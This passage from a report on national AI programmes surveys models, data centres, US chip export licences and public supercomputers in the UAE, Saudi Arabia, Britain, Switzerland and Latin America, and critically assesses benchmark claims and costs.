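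TII has since turned to small models. In January 2026 it released Falcon H1R 7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters based on TII's Falcon-H1, as Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) reported. It scored 88.1 percent on AIME-24, a set of American school mathematics competition problems, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. That is a good score for such a small model, but the questions had been public for nearly two years. TII also released Falcon-H1 Arabic that month and said it ranked first on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, in a press release carried by City AM, *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026). TII helped set up the leaderboard, so the ranking is not fully independent.

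The other institution is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which makes the K2 models. The first version of its reasoning model K2 Think, from 2025, was fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen. MBZUAI then trained a base model from scratch, *K2-V2* (2025), and used it for the 70-billion-parameter K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI (2026) called "fully sovereign".

The newest family, K2 Horizon, appeared on 3 September 2026 in six sizes. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and can run on a watch. The largest has 375 billion, with 23 billion active for each token. MBZUAI (2026) announced it was releasing every model with its training data, code and methods, which would let outsiders check what went into each one. The announcement may have been slightly premature for the largest model, since its model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, links to data and code but also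 describes their release as still to come.

The largest K2 Horizon model scores 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against a median of 18 for open-weight models of similar size, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. In August, LG's entry in the Korean contest also scored 31 and Motif's scored 47. Artificial Analysis revises the index, so scores from different months may not be exactly comparable. According to the model card, K2 Horizon gets 34.0 percent on a banking task that requires software tools, ahead of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but only 8.6 percent on a test of research-level physics, where the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 gets 20.9 percent.

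The UAE owns a capable model that it trained from scratch, but some of the people who know how to make the next one live in California, because MBZUAI's model institute has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi.

### Stargate UAE

The UAE's largest investment is in data centres. G42, an AI company controlled by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is leading construction of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

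Very little of this capacity was ready in 2026. The first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the campus, should start work by the end of the year. In late October, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) described them as expected, and on 17 November the press release *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (IT Business Net, 2026) described them as "supposed to be live this year". The UAE has other AI computing. For example, Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had chips there equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, but those belong to an American company's cloud.

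The UAE wants the campus to earn money as the country moves away from oil, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to as much as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia put its AI work into one company, HUMAIN, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the state's main investment vehicle, owns the company. HUMAIN took over ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that the Saudi data and AI authority had started. The authority built several early versions on Meta's Llama 2 and trained another from scratch. HUMAIN Chat, an Arabic chatbot released in Saudi Arabia in August 2025, uses a version with 34 billion parameters.

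HUMAIN announced its main chip deals within days of its launch. Nvidia would supply 18,000 of its GB300 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years. HUMAIN and the chip designer AMD planned to spend up to $10 billion on another 500 megawatts of capacity. In November 2025 HUMAIN also announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. These were plans, and most of the capacity was years away.

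HUMAIN now plans more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule, according to the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). In September 2026 it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion. The $2.5 billion would cover about 1.4% of that, enough for about 80 megawatts, though HUMAIN can also borrow and the state fund can add more.

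| Project | Announced capacity | Stage in the latest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Noetra, Japan | 140 MW | Construction from April 2027, opening in June 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, on a 5 GW campus | First 200 MW due by the end of 2026 |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW | Raising a first $2.5 billion; company says it is on schedule |

### How American licences control the chips

Nvidia can sell its best chips to Japan without much difficulty, but since October 2023 American rules have required a licence to sell them to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. American officials mainly fear that Chinese companies could get the chips or remote access to them.

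The seller, or an American cloud company that wants to install chips in the Gulf, applies for an export licence to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The application must identify the chips, the buyer and the intended use. The bureau consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, then either refuses the licence or grants it, usually with a limit on quantity and conditions on security and reporting. A political agreement such as the one for the Abu Dhabi campus makes approval more likely, but no chips can be exported until a licence covers them.

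Six months after the two countries announced the campus, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each if they met strict security and reporting requirements. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, each company's 35,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, which is about a third of Stargate UAE's first stage and just over 1 percent of HUMAIN's plan. American partners can apply for their own licences, as Microsoft did, but the Gulf states will need many more approvals to fill the buildings they have announced.

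In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Saudi Arabia's commitments are less specific. HUMAIN accepted the security and reporting conditions, and the kingdom had promised in May 2025 to invest $600 billion in the United States across many industries.

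Both states have therefore become more dependent on one foreign supplier. This makes sense if they aim to sell computing to the world, because customers want Nvidia's chips and American models. It is a much weaker strategy for protecting against a cut-off like the one in June 2026, especially for G42, which has given up the obvious Chinese alternative.

### The war with Iran

After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud customers in the region still faced disruption in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American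 troops and came under attack during the war.

The reported damage was to Amazon's sites, and both G42 and HUMAIN say their work is going to plan. Six people told Reuters that the UAE is nevertheless redesigning the campus. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with added protection from air attack. The other 4 gigawatts will probably be spread across several places in the country, some of them underground, and officials are considering mountain sites for military data. The new design also includes missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

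Smaller, scattered sites are harder to destroy but less useful for training a very large model, which works best when all the chips are close together. They are much better suited to running finished models, which is the service G42 hopes to export.

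## The UK, Switzerland and Latin America: public computers and open models

The UK, Switzerland and the countries that share a Latin American model have spent far less than Japan or the Gulf states, but more of what they paid for already works. Britain lets researchers and companies use a public supercomputer. Switzerland used a similar machine to train an open model from scratch, and a group led from Chile adapted one of Meta's models for about half a million dollars.

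### Britain's public supercomputers

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a pool of supercomputers that the British government pays for and lends out. India instead subsidises time on privately owned chips. Most of AIRR's capacity is in one machine, Isambard-AI, which opened in July 2025. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with 5,448 GH200 chips from Nvidia, which is also American.

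TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* reports that the machine cost £225 million to build and that the government is paying another £75 million to run it for five years. If every chip ran continuously for those five years, the total would come to about £1.26 per GPU-hour, close to the ₹140 that Indian suppliers bid for an hour on an H100. The true cost per hour used is higher because some chips will always be idle or under repair.

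Universities and companies apply for computing time through the AIRR. At the launch, the UK government promised priority to projects that support its goals, particularly economic growth and a better health service. Its Compute Roadmap, published the same day, also promised a new way of allocating time that favours national priorities. This makes the spending easier to defend, but researchers whose work has no obvious use may find it harder to get time on the machine.

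Between January and early June 2025, almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI's first 168 chips, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. The full machine can supply that many in about 18 hours. In the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*, Pontus Stenetorp of University College London says it helped his group produce multilingual language models. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, has used it with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training text.

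Under the roadmap, the UK government plans to invest up to £2 billion, including over £1 billion to make the AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. At Isambard-AI's price, twenty times the capacity would cost £4.5 billion. The target depends on a pound buying roughly four times as much computation by the time the government orders the chips. That is possible because chips improve quickly, but it leaves little room for delays or rising prices.

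Up to £750 million of the £2 billion is for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The Conservative government chose the city in 2023 for an £800 million machine. Labour cancelled the project in August 2024, saying the Conservatives had never set the money aside, then revived it in June 2025. techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the roadmap but complained that inconsistent policy had worsened a shortage of computing power, with many existing British systems due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

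### The Sovereign AI Unit and the hardware plan

Britain also invests in companies through its Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to help British AI firms grow, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report of January 2026. The companies it backs can also receive up to a million GPU-hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is equivalent to using the whole machine for about a week.

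Cosine, one of these companies, is developing a model called Lumen Sovereign for banks, defence firms and other regulated businesses. Its partners include BT, HSBC and BAE Systems. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reports that Cosine intends to train the model from scratch on data from more than 30 kinds of regulated work and have it in use by the end of 2026.

*AI safety and sovereignty*, by the law firm DWF, describes Lumen Sovereign as "positioned as the UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model". The word "frontier" is hard to justify. At 40 percent of peak speed, a million GPU-hours on these chips gives about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than SK Telecom used for A.X K1 and about 1/350 of the figure for Grok 4. Cosine may have more computing time than one maximum award, but it would need hundreds of times more to match Grok 4. It has a better chance with a specialised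 model. A bank checking customers for money laundering doesn't need a model that can do research-level physics, and Cosine's partners can supply examples of such checks that are not on the web.

Ownership is a weak point of the investment policy. Darling (2026) reports in *Who owns the future?* that, according to freedom-of-information disclosures, over a third of the firms in the government's main AI fund have American owners. These firms may still employ British engineers and train on British machines, but an American parent has to obey American export rules and can move the staff and intellectual property abroad. That may be acceptable if the purpose is growth, but if the purpose is to have suppliers that the US government cannot cut off, the fund needs conditions on who can own them.

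The government does not aim for complete independence. Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* reports that the Technology Secretary announced that Britain would develop an AI hardware plan, covering chips and the technologies behind them. She said the country should concentrate on a few things it does better than anyone else, so that others could not exclude it. In June 2026 Oliver Ilott, a senior official, said investments like the hardware plan would give Britain international influence. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that he also wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models.

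SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the UK government's plan at £1.1 billion. Also in June, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding to give open-source developers access to computers (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*).

The theory is that a country with something others need can bargain for what it lacks. This has worked for the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Britain has no comparable monopoly in AI hardware, and a successful chip design takes years to reach a data centre. The AIRR will probably keep depending on American chips for the rest of this decade.

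### Should Britain build its own model?

George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, argues that Britain needs its own AI because relying on foreign models has become too risky when suppliers could cut off access (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). The institute's November 2026 roadmap proposes a mid-sized British open-weight model.

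The think tank IPPR writes in *Locked in* that the United States has asked laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute is one of Britain's main sources of influence over American AI companies, so even a country that offers something useful can lose access.

In *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT*, the Tony Blair Institute, another think tank, argues against competing with the big chatbots. It would prefer a national open-source AI lab that builds on Britain's existing computing and research. This conflicts less with the Turing proposal than the title suggests, since a mid-sized open-weight model is not a ChatGPT, and a national lab could train one.

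The Turing Institute faces the harder question of what a British model would add to existing open models. South Korea and Switzerland can point to languages that American developers neglect, but those developers serve English best. Storing a copy of a foreign open-weight model would be a cheaper way to guard against losing access. The remaining benefits of a British model are control over the training data and the experience of building it. That experience is lost when the engineers leave, which is a reason to train models regularly.

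### Apertus, Switzerland's public model

Switzerland has already built roughly what the Turing Institute proposes. Its model, Apertus, was released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The centre's Alps machine in Lugano has more than 10,000 GH200 chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI.

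The developers trained both versions from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. For the larger one, the training-compute formula gives

6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about three times the figure for A.X K1 and one-eightieth of the figure for Grok 4. Running at 40 percent of its peak speed, the whole of Isambard-AI could do the same work in about 33 days. By the estimate above, the machine time would cost around £5.5 million, and staff, data and failed experiments would cost extra. Britain can afford a model of this size, but the machine time is equal to more than four of the Sovereign AI Unit's largest awards, and other users would have to wait.

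In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to show that developers could train a large model while respecting the wishes of the text's owners. They used only openly available data and followed robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells automated programs what they may collect. If a site was refusing AI crawlers in early 2025, they also removed its pages from collections that others had made years earlier. This removed about 8 percent of their English text and 4 percent of their text in other languages. The project's listed advisers included a lawyer from the Swiss firm Vischer.

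An opt-out file cannot protect every author, because many do not control the sites that carry their work, and someone else may have copied a page to a site with no restrictions. The team therefore also tried to stop the model from reciting its training text.

To limit word-for-word recall of training text, the Apertus team used a method called Goldfish loss. Ordinary training corrects a model's prediction of every token, but Goldfish loss skips the correction for about 2 percent of them. A formula applied to the preceding tokens chooses which ones to skip, so the same tokens are skipped each time a passage appears. Because the model isn't trained to predict those tokens in that passage, it may get one wrong when reproducing the text, and after that its output usually drifts away from the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by planting excerpts from old books in the training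 data, and found that the method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall. It works less well for a famous text that exists in many slightly different versions, because a small change in the preceding words changes which tokens are skipped.

The training data covers more than 1,800 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. About 40 percent of the data is not in English. Some of these languages may still be too rare in the data for the model to write them well, so the number of languages is a better measure of the effort to collect text than of the model's fluency.

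The 70-billion-parameter Apertus averaged 67.5 percent on a set of general language and reasoning tests, against 67.3 for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. These tests do not separate models well, since the smaller Apertus scored 65.8 with about a ninth of the parameters. The larger model was further behind in mathematics and coding. Its developers had not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind much of the recent progress in those subjects. Apertus showed that a respectable model can be built under strict data rules, but it was not among the world's best at release, and competing models have since improved a great deal.

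Apertus is more unusual for its openness than for its scores. The developers released the training code, data-preparation scripts, intermediate versions and final parameters under a licence that allows commercial use. Users can find out what kind of text Apertus was trained on, which is impossible with Llama or Qwen. The telecoms company Swisscom offered access to the model from the start.

The canton of Ticino's test of a fine-tuned Apertus for translating confidential documents is a good use of the model. Ticino is Italian-speaking in a mostly German-speaking country, so its officials constantly need translations, and they can run Apertus without sending files to a foreign company. They could also run other open-weight models on the canton's machines, so whether Ticino needed a Swiss model depends on how Apertus compares with a newer foreign model fine-tuned on the same documents, and on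 how much the canton values knowing where the training data came from.

### Latam-GPT and the cheaper route

Chile's President Gabriel Boric presented Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America, in February 2026. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) led the work, in which developers started with Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Latin American text. Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026) lists the project's partners at the launch as the Chilean government, the regional development bank CAF, Amazon's cloud business and the Chilean organisation Data Observatory.

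The first version of Latam-GPT had about $550,000 in funding and was trained on Amazon's cloud, according to Particle News' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America*. The project plans to do later training on a $4.5–5 million supercomputer at Chile's University of Tarapacá.

More than 75 institutions helped gather the text. The model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives a total of about 297 billion tokens from 20 countries, on subjects from food and festivals to politics and medicine. It lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages. According to Marca Chile (2026), Chile's promotion agency, the project aims to add Indigenous languages gradually.

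In *Latam GPT*, a set of slides by the leader of the project's main training stage, Florez (2026) estimates that continuing to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens costs $360,000, against $1.2 million for training a model of the same size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The continued training takes 1.26 × 10²³ operations, one-fiftieth of the computation for Apertus. The real saving is larger, because 2 trillion tokens are far too few for a competitive model. At the from-scratch price per token, training on Apertus's 15 trillion tokens would cost $9 million.

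Florez's estimated training time of six days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips is less believable, because each chip would have to run at about twice its normal peak speed for training. At 40 percent of that peak, training would take about four weeks, which a university consortium could still manage.

Adapting a Llama model is inexpensive, but users have to accept Meta's licence. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* notes that an adapted model also keeps the base model's way of dividing words into tokens. A method designed mainly for English may split Indigenous words into many small fragments, which makes them slower to process and harder for the model to learn.

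### What the extra training gained and lost

CENIA released LatamGPT's parameters on 1 June 2026 without test results. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, by the independent researcher vgaraujov, then compared it with three other models on tests in Spanish. One was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's own instruction-trained version of the base model that LatamGPT uses. The other two were newer and less than half the size.

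| Test (scores in percent) | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: Latin American facts | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: regional culture | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: academic reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

CENIA made the first two tests, CHOCLO and Trueque. CHOCLO has more than 100,000 questions, so Latam-GPT's lead of 1.9 points over Llama is real but small. Trueque has only 500 questions, so a lead of 2.6 points could be chance. Latam-GPT trails Llama by much more in academic reasoning, at almost 16 points, and in mathematics, at 10. The two models scored about the same on a fifth test, of medical exam questions.

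vgaraujov credits the regional text for Latam-GPT's lead over Gemma and Qwen on CHOCLO. Most of that lead was probably there already, because Meta's version of Llama beats Gemma by 6.3 points without any of CENIA's data, and Latam-GPT beats it by 8.2. A large older model may simply remember more obscure facts than a small new one. The regional text seems to account for only the last two points, and it did not help enough on Trueque, where Gemma won easily.

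The likely cause of the losses is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model had already learned. The test cannot prove this, because Meta and CENIA also gave their models different instruction training, and Meta's may have been better. But Florez's slides give an example of the same danger, in which the score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, fell from 73 to 63 percent. They also show attempts to limit the damage by changing the parameters more slowly and mixing science and mathematics text back into the training.

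*Local Knowledge at a Price*, a companion piece by vgaraujov, argues that the project's data may be worth more than its model. Newer open models will soon replace any current one, but developers can use a good regional archive with all of them. For example, they could let a model look up relevant documents before it answers, which adds local knowledge without changing its parameters or making it forget what it had learned. That would probably have served a Chilean hospital or ministry better than the first Latam-GPT. Training the model did give engineers in the region experience that an archive alone would not, and the search for training data brought many institutions together. CENIA has to publish the archive before anyone else can use it, and the model card still lists the dataset as coming soon.
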